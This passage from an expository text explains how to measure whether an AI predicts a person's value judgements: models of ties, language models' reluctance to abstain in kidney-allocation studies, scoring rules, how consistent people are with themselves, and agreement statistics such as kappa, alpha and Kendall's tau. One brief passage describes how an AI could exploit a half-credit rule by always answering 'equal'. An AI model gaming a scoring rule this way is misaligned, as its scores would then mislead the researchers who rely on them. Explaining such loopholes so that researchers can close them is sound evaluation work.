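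P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper had published a different version in 1967. They assume that people notice a difference only when it is large enough, and their parameter θ, which is at least 1, sets how large:

P(A chosen) = a / (a + θb) and P(B chosen) = b / (b + θa).

The remaining probability goes to a tie. With the same strengths and θ = 2, the person picks nature with probability 4/6 and thrift with probability 1/9, which leaves 2/9 for a tie.

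The two models give different results when a researcher drops the ties. In Davidson's example, nature still beats thrift by four to one among the remaining answers, which matches their strengths. In Rao and Kupper's, nature wins by six to one, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to those answers would exaggerate the gap. Dropping ties is therefore harmless only under some assumptions about why people give them.

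Davidson's model also suggests another reading of the first kidney study. Suppose that people follow it when they can flip a coin and follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry model when they can't. In the nature and thrift example, splitting the ties evenly would give nature 5/7 of the answers, or 71 percent, although it would win 80 percent under forced choice. Dropping the ties gives the right figure for this one pair. Across many people and pairs, though, it removes more of the close calls than of the easy ones, and so inflates the favourite's share. The forced result should then fall between the two, as it did in McElfresh and colleagues' data. Their first study rules out the idea that people who want a coin flip have no preference at all, but not the idea that they find the options close. (Close calls also tend to be the ones on which people change their answers.)

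Neither model can distinguish conflict from indifference, because both still depend only on the ratio between the strengths, as the original model does.

### Language models seldom hesitate

The AI being tested may also be reluctant to call a tie. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models from 2024 and 2025 the same 14 kidney decisions that people had faced, 60 times per model. Even when the models had to choose a patient, their answers varied less than people's. About 17 percent of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with between 0.2 and 6.2 percent for the eight models whose figures the paper lists.

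Adding "flip a coin" as an option changed little. People used it across nearly all decisions, whereas the models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still far less than people did.

To test whether the models were avoiding the coin flip in particular or any option that left the choice unmade, Dickerson and colleagues replaced it with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The models still rarely took the third option, though the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did. Raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, made GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flip a coin almost every time, but much of their output was then gibberish.

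A further experiment asked language models to predict a particular person's decisions rather than make their own. Each model saw 20 of the person's kidney decisions and predicted the other 20. When flipping a coin was an option, the models were right 43 to 54 percent of the time. A simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 answers was right 71 percent of the time, and a small neural network 76 percent. The 20 answers evidently contained information about the person that the language models did not use.

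The researchers also trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. None of the models flipped a coin before training. All four did afterwards, but more than 60 percent of their coin flips came where the human had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three quarters of the human coin flips. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the training examples described the patients but not the person answering. The models therefore couldn't tell people who often flipped a coin from people who never did.

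Today's models are much stronger and may report ties more often, but an AI may not report a tie just because the instructions allow it. A researcher can check this by first comparing how often the AI and the person concerned call a tie, and then whether they do so on the same pairs.

### Four ways to score an abstention

The researcher has to decide what to do with missing answers. In the Dutch energy study, the evaluators answered "I do not know" in 281 of 1,047 comparisons, or 27 percent, and Liscio and colleagues dropped these. Suppose an AI had matched about 613 of the other 766 answers, or 80 percent, a higher rate than any method in the study achieved. Its score would depend heavily on how the 281 were counted.

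| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop abstentions | 613 / 766 | 80% |
| Count them as errors | 613 / 1,047 | 59% |
| Give half credit | (613 + 140.5) / 1,047 | 72% |
| Report coverage with accuracy | 766 / 1,047 and 613 / 766 | 80% accuracy on 73% of comparisons |

If the residents themselves had settled the 281 missing comparisons, the AI might have been wrong about all of them or right about all of them, so its accuracy over the full set could be anywhere from 59 to 85 percent. The true figure would probably be below 80 percent, since comparisons that a human reader can't settle are likely to be hard for an AI reading the same text, but we can't confirm that from the evaluators' answers.

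When an outside evaluator abstains, reporting coverage with accuracy is the best of the four rules. Counting the abstention as an error penalizes the AI for thin evidence, and giving half credit records a result that nobody observed. Dropping the abstention is reasonable as long as the researcher says how many answers are missing and doesn't apply the 80 percent figure to everyone.

The problem changes when the AI is the one that abstains. If abstentions count as errors, the AI should always guess, because a guess might be right. Half credit doesn't help much either. In a choice between two items, an AI with well-judged confidence has at least a 50 percent chance of being right about the one it thinks more likely, so it never gains by abstaining. To reward an AI for admitting ignorance, the researcher has to make wrong answers cost something. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention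 earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points, then answering pays only when the chance of being right is above

k / (k + 1).

With a penalty of 3 points, the AI should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. The right penalty depends on what the estimate is for. A wrong guess about whether someone puts privacy above convenience is more serious in an app that can share their medical records than in one that recommends films.

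A tie from the person concerned is an answer, not a missing one, so the AI should get full credit for predicting it. An AI can exploit a rule that also gives half credit when only the person or only the AI calls a tie. If a person calls 20 percent of pairs a tie, an AI that answers "equal" every time gets full credit on those and half credit on the rest, for a total of 60 percent, without learning anything about the person.

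Differences in coverage can also make accuracy scores misleading. Suppose one AI answers all 100 pairs and gets 75 right, while another answers only 60 and gets 51 right. The second has the higher accuracy, at 85 percent against 75. But if the first AI got 54 of those same 60 pairs right, it was more accurate on the pairs both answered, and it also got 21 of the other 40 right.

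## How often do people give the same answer twice?

A person may answer some of the same questions differently a week later. Suppose an AI predicts a person's choices in 100 pairs of cases and gets 80 right. It may have misjudged the person on the other 20. Or it may have predicted their usual answer every time, and they gave a different one 20 times because they were tired, misread a detail or had no clear preference. The researcher can't tell which happened from a single round of answers, so they have to ask some of the questions again.

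### Ten rounds of kidney decisions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave people kidney decisions like those in McElfresh and colleagues' studies. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and participants could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, once each in the first study and twice each in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeats harder to spot.

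They meant three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years for a kidney. The second would gain twenty years, but had no dependants and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. The first patient got 53 percent of the choices.

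Response stability is the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer when shown the same comparison repeatedly, so someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80 percent stable. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second. They analysed only those who gave at least half of the 600 answers, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

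| Repeated pairs | Stability, first study | Stability, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to be easy | 99.0%, 99.0%, 99.5% | 99.0%, 99.4%, 99.6% |
| Meant to be controversial | 89.7%, 93.9%, 95.3% | 85.8%, 86.4%, 87.9% |

Only one of the first study's "controversial" pairs really divided people, and answers to it were the least stable, at 89.7 percent. In the second study, all three controversial pairs did. Only 5 of that study's 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs, and individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50 to 100 percent.

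People are probably a little less consistent than these averages imply. Stability can't fall below 50 percent, and even someone who answered ten times by tossing a fair coin would appear 62 percent stable on average. The averages also leave out more than a third of the recruits because they gave too few answers, and these people may have been less careful.

### Careless answers and close calls

Boerstler and colleagues found little sign that carelessness explains the inconsistency. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of cases. On the controversial pairs, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds on average) than over answers that followed it (9 to 10 seconds). Having many features to compare doesn't seem to be the cause either. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed on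 all five features, and people were still 99 percent stable.

Close calls explain more of the changed answers. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers to get a weight for every feature, then used the weights to score each patient. People answered more consistently when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial pairs. The method may produce part of this correlation, because the repeated pairs made up a fifth of the answers used to fit the model, and changing an answer on a pair brings its two scores closer together.

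Close calls also reveal the most about a person's weights, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, so a researcher can't simply leave them out. The pairs on which two AI methods disagree probably include many close calls. If the person gives their usual answer to such pairs only 70 percent of the time, a method that always predicts the usual answer will match 70 percent of their answers, and the other method will match 30 percent.

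Rushing does make people less consistent when they have very little time. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) repeated questions within the same survey, with a few others in between. Most of the repeated questions were choices between two political candidates described by a list of attributes. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent of respondents changed their answer. With a limit of two seconds, answers were no more consistent than coin tosses. With six seconds, 26 percent of people changed their answer. Among people who could take as long as they liked, the rate levelled off at about 22 percent after ten seconds, so extra time removed the careless answers but much of the inconsistency remained.

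Better wording may not make people's answers more consistent. Jenke and King compared four older survey questions with versions that followed better survey practice, and none of the changes made a significant difference to consistency. The kind of question matters much more. Hardly anyone changed their answer about their gender, but 53 percent changed their answer to a long question asking them to place their views on environmental regulation on a seven-point scale. Seven options leave more room for a different answer than two do, but the question was also hard to follow.

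### A changed rule or just changed answers?

The six repeated pairs are a small part of the choices each person made. To use the rest, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and had it predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients (5.76 million in the second study). They then counted how often a person's models from two sessions agreed.

Two such models might disagree simply because 60 answers are too few to learn from. To measure this, the researchers simulated people who always follow a fixed rule, and gave them the same pairs that the real people saw. In the second study, the rule gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer. If they have waited equally long, it goes to the one with more elderly dependants, then to the one who would gain more years of life, and so on. The table gives the average agreement between random forests, which are models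 that combine many decision trees.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of a simulated person with a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Two sessions of the same real person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different real people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

In the second study, models of a perfectly consistent person disagreed on about 11 percent of pairs, which must come from the models and the limited data. Models of real people disagreed on a further 9 percent. Boerstler and colleagues take this extra disagreement as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

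People's priorities may have changed, but the comparison can't distinguish a person whose priorities change from one who keeps the same priorities and makes mistakes on close calls. The simulated people did neither. A better test would simulate a person with constant weights who makes mistakes as often as real people do. If models of that person also agreed on about 80 percent of pairs, there would be no need to assume that anyone's priorities had changed.

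The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with others. But each model in the last row learned from all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while those in the middle row had at most 60. With equal amounts of data, the gap would probably be larger.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Let s be the probability that a person gives their usual answer to a pair. Assume for now that s is the same for every pair and that each answer is independent of the last. A perfect AI always names the usual answer, so it matches a new answer with probability s. Two of the person's own answers match if both are the usual one or if neither is:

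P(two answers match) = s² + (1 − s)².

With s = 0.86, as on the controversial kidney pairs, the perfect AI scores 86 percent, but the person matches their earlier answer only 76 percent of the time (0.74 + 0.02). The AI scores higher because its prediction is compared with a single answer that might differ from the person's usual choice, whereas either answer might differ when the person repeats a question.

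The formula also implies that a person with s = 0.86 would change 24 percent of their answers on a second asking, close to the 23 percent that Jenke and King observed. The match is partly luck, because stability varies so much with the question. But it shows that "86 percent stable" and "a quarter of people change their answer" can describe the same behaviour.

An imperfect AI sometimes gets lucky. If it knows the usual answer for a share q of the pairs, it also scores when it is wrong about the usual answer and the person happens to stray:

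accuracy = q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − s).

For the AI that got 80 of 100 choices right, if s is 0.86, then q is (0.80 − 0.14)/0.72, or about 92 percent. About 13 of the 20 misses come from the person straying, and 7 from the AI being wrong about them. If the person were perfectly consistent, all 20 would be the AI's mistakes.

In reality s varies from pair to pair, and this affects the calculation. Suppose s is 1 for half of the pairs and 0.72 for the rest. The average is still 0.86, but the person's answers now match 80 percent of the time. A researcher who treated all the pairs as alike would work back from that 80 percent to a ceiling of 89 percent, which is too high. For questions with two options, an overall match rate m therefore gives only an upper limit:

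ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2m − 1)) / 2.

### Dividing by self-consistency

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to allow for inconsistency in people's answers. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. A language model used each person's interview to predict their first set of answers.

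The model got 68.85 percent right, while participants reproduced 81.25 percent of their own answers. For each person, the researchers divided the first figure by the second:

normalised accuracy = AI's accuracy / person's own consistency.

The average was 0.85, which led to the claim that the AI replicates people's answers "85% as accurately as participants replicate their own answers two weeks later".

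In a later analysis, the model was least accurate about people who hadn't finished high school and people with very low incomes, and these groups also changed their own answers the most. Without a correction for this, raw accuracy would understate how well the model infers their values. But dividing by self-consistency overcorrects, as this table shows for an AI that correctly predicts a person's usual answer to exactly 90 percent of two-option questions.

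| Chance of usual answer (s) | AI's accuracy | Person's own consistency | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86.0% | 90.5% | 0.95 |
| 86% | 78.8% | 75.9% | 1.04 |
| 70% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 1.14 |

The AI has equally good information about all three people, but its score rises as they become less consistent. A score of 1 still leaves room for improvement, because with s at 0.86, a perfect AI would score 0.86/0.76, or 1.13.

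Part of a normalised score can also come from guesswork. In the original study, a model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. Using the two-hour interview raised the score to 0.85, which is a real improvement, but only of 0.14.

The method is even less reliable for correlations. Park and colleagues also predicted scores on the Big Five personality traits and averaged the ratios across people. A few people with very low self-consistency can dominate such an average. In the original results, the ratios averaged 0.80, with a standard deviation of 1.88, so some must have been far outside any sensible range.

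The researchers have since revised and retitled the paper, and the new version is more careful. It uses a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and drops 27 survey questions that resembled questions in the interview. Given a person's interview and other survey answers, the model predicts 72.8 percent of the remaining answers correctly, while participants repeat 79.5 percent of their own answers. The main text now reports both figures together, and the normalised scores appear only in a supplementary table. The normalised score for personality traits is 1.00, although the model's average correlation with people's trait scores was 0.86 and their own retest correlation was 0.95.

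For correlations, the new version also applies a correction that Charles Spearman devised in 1904. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the person's reliability and the AI's, where reliability is the correlation between two rounds of answers. Across people, the interview-based model's predictions of personality traits correlated 0.56 with participants' answers. The retest correlation was 0.86 for participants and 0.98 for the AI, so Spearman's correction gives 0.61. Dividing by 0.86 alone would give 0.65, because it treats 0.86 as the highest possible correlation, although a perfect predictor could reach 0.93, the square root of 0.86.

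Even comparing the AI's accuracy with people's own consistency can make the AI seem closer to perfect than it is. When the researchers ran the interview-based model twice for 200 participants, it gave the same answer to 96 percent of the survey questions, while those participants repeated 80 percent of their answers over two weeks. An AI that consistent could in principle match people's answers more often than they match their own. On the 52 questions with two possible answers, participants matched themselves 88.4 percent of the time, which limits the AI's possible score to at most 94 percent. The AI given both the interview and the survey answers scored 83.8 percent. It was about five points below participants' own consistency, but may have had as much as ten points left to gain.

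In the revised paper, Park and colleagues also scored the same predictions against the second round of answers instead of the first, and accuracy fell from 72.8 to 70.7 percent. The accuracy of a model given only demographic facts barely changed. The better-informed model had also been given each person's other answers from the first round, so its predictions may have partly reflected how that person was answering that day. In a values check, held-out choices should therefore come from a later sitting than the evidence the AI learned from.

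Other researchers can make similar comparisons with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset on 2,058 Americans. Its fourth round repeats 17 tasks from earlier rounds. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses the dataset to test AI imitations of particular people. The study treats one set of human answers as the gold standard, but it separately measures whether the AI can tell people apart on a given task and whether it reproduces one person's pattern across many items. A single accuracy figure can blur these two measures, which can differ greatly. In the revised results from Park and colleagues, the interview-based model's personality predictions correlated 0.83 with a person's pattern across the five traits, but only 0.56 across people.

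### Going round in circles

A person can also be inconsistent within a single sitting, without seeing any pair twice. They may choose nature over thrift, thrift over fairness, and fairness over nature. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith called this a circular triad, and in 1940 they proposed a coefficient of consistence based on the number of these triads in a set of answers.

Suppose someone compares five values in pairs, which makes ten comparisons. Nine of the answers fit the order fairness, nature, security, thrift, tradition, but in the other comparison this person picks thrift over fairness.

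| Value | Beats | Wins | Pairs of values it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | nature, security, tradition | 3 | 3 |
| Nature | security, thrift, tradition | 3 | 3 |
| Security | thrift, tradition | 2 | 1 |
| Thrift | fairness, tradition | 2 | 1 |
| Tradition | none | 0 | 0 |

Five values make ten possible triads. In a triad that isn't circular, exactly one value beats both of the others. A value with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triads, which the last column gives for each value. The column adds up to 8, so the other two triads are circular. One is made up of fairness, nature and thrift, and the other of fairness, security and thrift.

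The coefficient compares this number, d, with the largest number possible, which is (n³ − n)/24 for an odd number of values n and (n³ − 4n)/24 for an even one. Five values can produce at most five circular triads, so

coefficient = 1 − d / (largest possible d) = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

A coefficient of 1 means the answers form a perfect ranking, but it doesn't mean the person would repeat them. If the person had reversed only security and thrift, which are neighbours in the order, the answers would have formed a different ranking with no circular triads, whereas reversing only fairness and tradition, at opposite ends, would have created three. The coefficient therefore misses slips between neighbours, which are probably the most common kind, since people waver most on close calls. With only five values, someone who answers at random will produce a perfect ranking about 12 percent of the time.

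Circular triads also limit how many answers an AI can match, but only for some kinds of estimate. An AI that infers a ranking or fits a Bradley-Terry model must get at least one answer wrong in every circular triad. In the worked case, the best possible ranking matches nine of the ten answers. An AI that predicts each pair separately could match all ten, and this would count as real accuracy if the person gave the same circular answers a week later. They might do so because they think of household budgets when they compare thrift with fairness and of holidays when they compare thrift with nature. Repeating the comparisons would show whether the circular answers were a mistake or a consistent pattern.

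### Noise, a changed mind or a conflict?

Jenke and King count a changed answer as instability only if nothing relevant has happened in between and the person has forgotten the first answer. These conditions conflict, because a long gap helps people forget but also gives them time to learn something new. Jenke and King repeated the question after a few others. They cite an earlier study in which none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a question twice, although some may have noticed and said nothing. People who remember their first answer may repeat it out of habit, which would make the ceiling look too high.

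The order of the answers can show that someone has changed their mind. Someone who picks privacy five times and then safety five times has the same stability, 50 percent, as someone who alternates at random. But ten tosses of a fair coin switch between heads and tails exactly once less than 2 percent of the time, so the first person has probably changed their view, especially if they can say why. A researcher who wants to know what this person values now should use the later answers. An AI that learned from older messages may have been right when it made its estimate.

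Random slips don't call for a new estimate, because the person's usual answer is still the right one, but the AI can't match every departure from it. Jenke and King argue that much of this randomness is part of how people make decisions. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote for four offices. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right on each vote, but 45 percent of respondents didn't do so. Across eight such experiments, about half of the respondents departed from the best strategy. However, some may have split their votes deliberately to hedge, which doesn't show that they would vary their answer to a single question about what matters to them.

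Inner conflict can also make people alternate between answers. On one well-known account, people hold several competing considerations and answer according to whichever comes to mind. Jenke and King tested this by putting the same prompt, such as a suggestion that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age, before both presentations of a question. If passing thoughts caused the changes, the prompts should have made people more consistent, but they made almost no difference. This counts against that explanation for wavering between political candidates, though someone torn between two values that are always on their mind may waver without any prompt.

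Indifference is harder to rule out. Boerstler and colleagues note that a person who doesn't mind which of two similar patients gets the kidney can pick a different one each time and still be following a stable strategy. Difficulty explains the slower answers in their study better than indifference does, but this isn't proof that people found the choices difficult. The simplest remedy is to let people answer "the two are equal" or "I'm torn" on the final repeat.

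### How many repeats are worth the cost?

Two rounds are enough to estimate the ceiling for a group, and the second needn't include every pair. If 20 people each repeat 30 randomly chosen pairs, the researcher gets 600 tests of consistency. Thirty repeats are too few to estimate one person's ceiling, because a match rate of 76 percent would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Finding someone's usual answer to a particular pair takes more. The table shows how often the majority of several answers is the usual one.

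| Chance of usual answer each time | One answer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 86% | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% |

At 86 percent reliability, three answers per pair are worth collecting because they raise the highest score a perfect AI could get from 86 to 95 percent. The third is needed only when the first two differ, so the average is 2.24 questions per pair. For the 45 pairs among Schwartz's ten original values, that means about 101 questions instead of 135. Repetition helps least when the person barely prefers one value to the other. At 60 percent reliability, even five answers leave the researcher wrong about a third of the time, and it makes more sense to record the pair as nearly tied.

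Finding out why someone's answers change takes the most repeats. In *Measuring Issue Preferences*, Feldman (1989) argued that surveys with three rounds provide too little information to tell whether answers are unstable because people lack real attitudes or because their attitudes are measured with error. Ten rounds can at least show whether a person switched once or kept going back and forth, but few people will sit through ten rounds of 45 pairs. Repeating a few pairs hidden among new ones, as Boerstler and colleagues did, is more practical.

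## How should agreement be measured?

Once the judge and the AI have answered the same comparisons, the simplest summary is the share of their answers that match:

agreement = matching answers / all comparisons.

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. For the two outside evaluators in the Dutch energy study, it was 122/269, or 45.35 percent. Anyone can understand and verify this figure, and every values check should report it. But it doesn't show whether 45 percent is good, because two judges guessing at random would match, on average, half the time with two possible answers and a third of the time with three.

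### Allowing for chance

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far two judges get beyond the matches they would produce by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each judge uses each answer. If one judge answers "equal" 10 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, they would both say it by chance in 0.10 × 0.50, or 5 percent, of comparisons. Total chance agreement is the sum of these products over all possible answers.

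Turning the formula round gives the chance agreement behind the Dutch evaluators' kappa of 0.247, which Liscio and colleagues report without it:

chance agreement = (0.4535 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.27.

With "I do not know" removed, the evaluators could choose the first value, the second value, or equal. If two judges use three answers in the same proportions, their chance agreement can't be lower than one third. So if the calculation used these three answers, the evaluators must have used them in different proportions. For example, one evaluator might have called 10 percent of pairs equal and the other evaluator 50 percent, with each splitting the rest evenly between the two values. Their chance agreement would then be 0.45 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.275.

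Other proportions would fit too, but the most likely explanation seems to be that the evaluators differed in how readily they called a tie, because neither had an obvious reason to favour the value that came first in the question. Some of their disagreement may have been about how close two values must be to count as equal, rather than about the residents. Researchers can check for this by reporting how often each judge gave each answer.

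Liscio and colleagues describe 0.247 as "fair" agreement. The label comes from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, on which kappas up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary, and a study of 269 comparisons couldn't distinguish a kappa of 0.20 from one of 0.21. Even if every answer were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the Dutch kappa would run from about 0.17 to 0.33, which covers both "slight" and "fair". The labels also don't account for how the judgements will be used. A kappa of 0.25 might be good enough for deciding which residents to consult first, but not for telling a resident what she values.

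### When 95 percent agreement is worth nothing

Kappa can be low even when almost all the answers match. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives an example from a dataset in which experts rated the consistency of news article summaries from 1 to 5, and 89 percent of the summaries received a 5. Someone who answered 5 every time without reading anything would match the experts 89 percent of the time. Chance agreement would also be 89 percent, so kappa would be 0.

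When most people give the same answer about their values, researchers need a large sample before they can trust kappa. Suppose 100 people say whether family or power matters more to them, and 95 choose family. An AI that predicts "family" for everyone matches 95 percent of the answers but has a kappa of 0, which is fair because it has not distinguished between people. Now suppose a better AI correctly identifies three of the five people who chose power, but wrongly predicts power for two who chose family. It matches 96 percent of the answers, only one point more, yet its kappa is 0.58. The whole improvement depends on its predictions for five people.

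The way researchers code the answers can also inflate kappa. If they show the two values in random order and record only whether people picked the first or the second, both answers will be about equally common, so chance agreement becomes 50 percent. The AI that says "family" for everyone then gets a kappa of (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.9, although the same predictions get a kappa of 0 when the answers are coded by value.

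This problem is hard to avoid in a check with 45 pairs of values, because "first" and "second" are the only labels that all the questions share. Kappa is then twice the agreement minus one, and the AI gets full credit for predicting what most people prefer. Researchers can instead calculate kappa separately for each pair of values, across everyone who compared that pair. If too few people did, they can report how often a prediction based on the group's average values would have matched people's judgements.

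### Counting near misses

Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike. On a six-point questionnaire, an AI that answers 5 when the person answered 6 does as badly as one that answers 1. The most common version of weighted kappa squares the gap between the two ratings, so that larger misses count more:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

Suppose a person answers four questions with 6, 5, 2 and 1, and the AI predicts 5, 5, 3 and 1. The gaps are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the average squared gap is 0.5. To find the average squared gap expected by chance, the researcher compares each of the person's answers with each of the AI's predictions. Across these 16 pairs, it is 7. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/7, or 0.93. Ordinary kappa is only 0.38, because it counts the two predictions that were off by one as complete disagreements.

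Weighted kappa also suits pairwise comparisons that allow ties, since "equal" lies between the other two answers. If a person chooses privacy over safety, squared weights treat a predicted tie as a quarter as serious an error as predicting safety. Linear weights treat it as half as serious, so researchers should report which weights they used.

A high weighted kappa is easier to get when the true ratings are spread out. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, had a language model rate 229 acts on a five-point scale from extreme wrong to extreme virtue. Its ratings matched the median of three human annotators for 90.4 percent of the acts and were within one point for all but one, giving a weighted kappa of 0.969. But the acts ranged from dumping toxic waste in a neighbourhood's water source to pulling strangers from a burning car, so random guesses would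 often have been far off, and the model's small misses lowered kappa very little by comparison.

When nearly everyone gives similar ratings, weighted kappa can be close to 0 even if most predictions are within a point of the actual ratings. This probably happened with freedom of thought in the study by Yun and colleagues. A researcher therefore can't conclude from two weighted kappas alone that an AI understands one value better than another.

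### Several judges, with gaps

Kappa in its basic form needs two judges who have answered the same questions. In practice, a study may have five evaluators who each had time for only some of the comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, can handle any number of judges and missing answers:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

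In this example, three judges compare values for the same person. A means the judge picked the first value, B means the judge picked the second, and a dash means the judge didn't answer.

| Comparison | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | – |
| 3 | A | B | A |
| 4 | – | B | B |
| 5 | A | – | – |

Comparison 5 drops out because it has only one answer, so there is nothing to compare it with. That leaves ten answers, five of each kind. The judges disagree only on comparison 3, where two of the three pairs of judges gave different answers. Since three of the ten answers belong to this comparison, the observed disagreement is 3/10 × 2/3, or 0.20. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the ten differ. After the first draw, five of the remaining nine answers differ from the one drawn, so this probability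 is 5/9, or 0.56. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.56, or 0.64.

Alpha can also treat close answers as smaller disagreements than distant ones. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the three annotators rated how good or bad each act was and recorded which moral concern it involved, such as care or loyalty. Pairs of annotators gave identical answers more often about the moral concern (92.1 percent) than about the rating (88.8 percent), but alpha was higher for the rating (0.948 against 0.895). Ratings have an order, so a one-point difference counted as only a small disagreement, whereas a disagreement between care and loyalty counted in full.

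Kappa and alpha can differ even with two judges and no missing answers, because alpha pools everyone's answers before estimating chance agreement. When the judges use the answers in different proportions, that estimate is lower for kappa than for alpha. With three possible answers, the disagreement expected by chance can't be much more than two thirds. The Dutch evaluators disagreed on 54.65 percent of their shared comparisons, so their alpha can't be higher than about 0.18. On the scale of Landis and Koch, the kappa for these 269 pairs of answers is "fair" and the alpha is "slight".

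Alpha leaves out missing answers, which is harmless if judges ran out of time. But if they skipped the comparisons they found hardest, alpha will make them look more consistent than they are.

### Comparing whole rankings

When both the person and the AI have ranked all the values, the researcher can compare the two rankings one pair of values at a time. Kemeny distance adds up the differences:

distance = ½ × Σ |x(j, k) − y(j, k)|, summed over every ordered pair of different values j and k.

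Here x(j, k) is 1 if the first ranking puts j above k, −1 if it puts j below k, and 0 if the two tie, and y(j, k) is defined the same way for the second ranking. A pair that the rankings put in opposite orders adds 2 to the distance, a pair tied in only one ranking adds 1, and any other pair adds nothing. Five values make ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20.

The Dutch resident from the earlier worked example divided the points in a way that gave the ranking on the left. Suppose this resident's motivations gave the ranking on the right.

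| Rank | From choices | From motivations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost-effectiveness | Leadership |
| 2 | Cooperation | Cost-effectiveness |
| 3 | Nature and landscape | Nature and landscape |
| 4 | Leadership | Self-determination |
| 5 | Self-determination | Cooperation |

Leadership has moved above cost-effectiveness, cooperation, and nature and landscape. Cooperation has also dropped below nature and landscape and below self-determination. Five pairs are therefore in opposite orders, which gives a distance of 10.

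Kendall's tau uses the same counts but runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Here tau is (5 − 5)/10, or 0. If neither ranking has ties, the share of matching pairs is (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.6 means the rankings agree on 80 percent of pairs.

Ties make these numbers harder to interpret. A ranking in which all five values tie is at distance 10 from every complete ranking, because each of the ten pairs adds 1. A distance of 10 can therefore mean that two rankings contradict each other on half of their pairs, or that one of them contains no information. Tau as defined above is 0 in both cases. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties, but it is undefined when all the values tie, because its formula then divides by zero.

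This matters for the Dutch residents, whose two rankings were 8.0 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. That distance could come from four contradictions in every ten pairs, which would be serious inconsistency, or from eight ties and no contradictions.

A resident who mentions only one value, nature and landscape, leaves the other four tied. Those four make six pairs, so the distance from any complete ranking is at least 6, even if the resident's points also put nature and landscape first. For a resident who mentions two values once each, the distance is at least 4. Ties like these probably account for much of the average distance.

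Ties can also hide a lack of evidence. If a resident gave all 100 points to inhabitants doing it themselves and wrote nothing, everything would tie in both rankings, and the distance between them would be 0. Researchers should report contradictions and one-sided ties separately, along with how many pairs each ranking leaves tied.

Kemeny distance and tau also weight every pair equally. Swapping the top two values changes either measure as much as swapping the bottom two, although the top usually matters more to people using the ranking. Reporting how often the AI identified the person's top value would add a measure that focuses on the top.

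### Ten answers from one person are not ten people

A confidence interval shows how much a result might change with a different sample. The usual formula assumes that every answer is independent, but answers from the same person rarely are. Someone who misunderstands the instructions will probably do so throughout, and the AI will repeatedly be wrong about a person with unusual priorities.

Zhang and colleagues allowed for this in a study of 25 people. Each participant answered ten questions about which of two people was morally better, based on two things each had done. Five questions had a clearly stronger candidate. The other five were close, and compared someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong to someone with two minor virtues. The researchers counted how often participants chose the candidate that ten language models rated higher on average. These ratings were the models'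 own moral judgements rather than estimates of the participants' values, but the statistical problem is the same.

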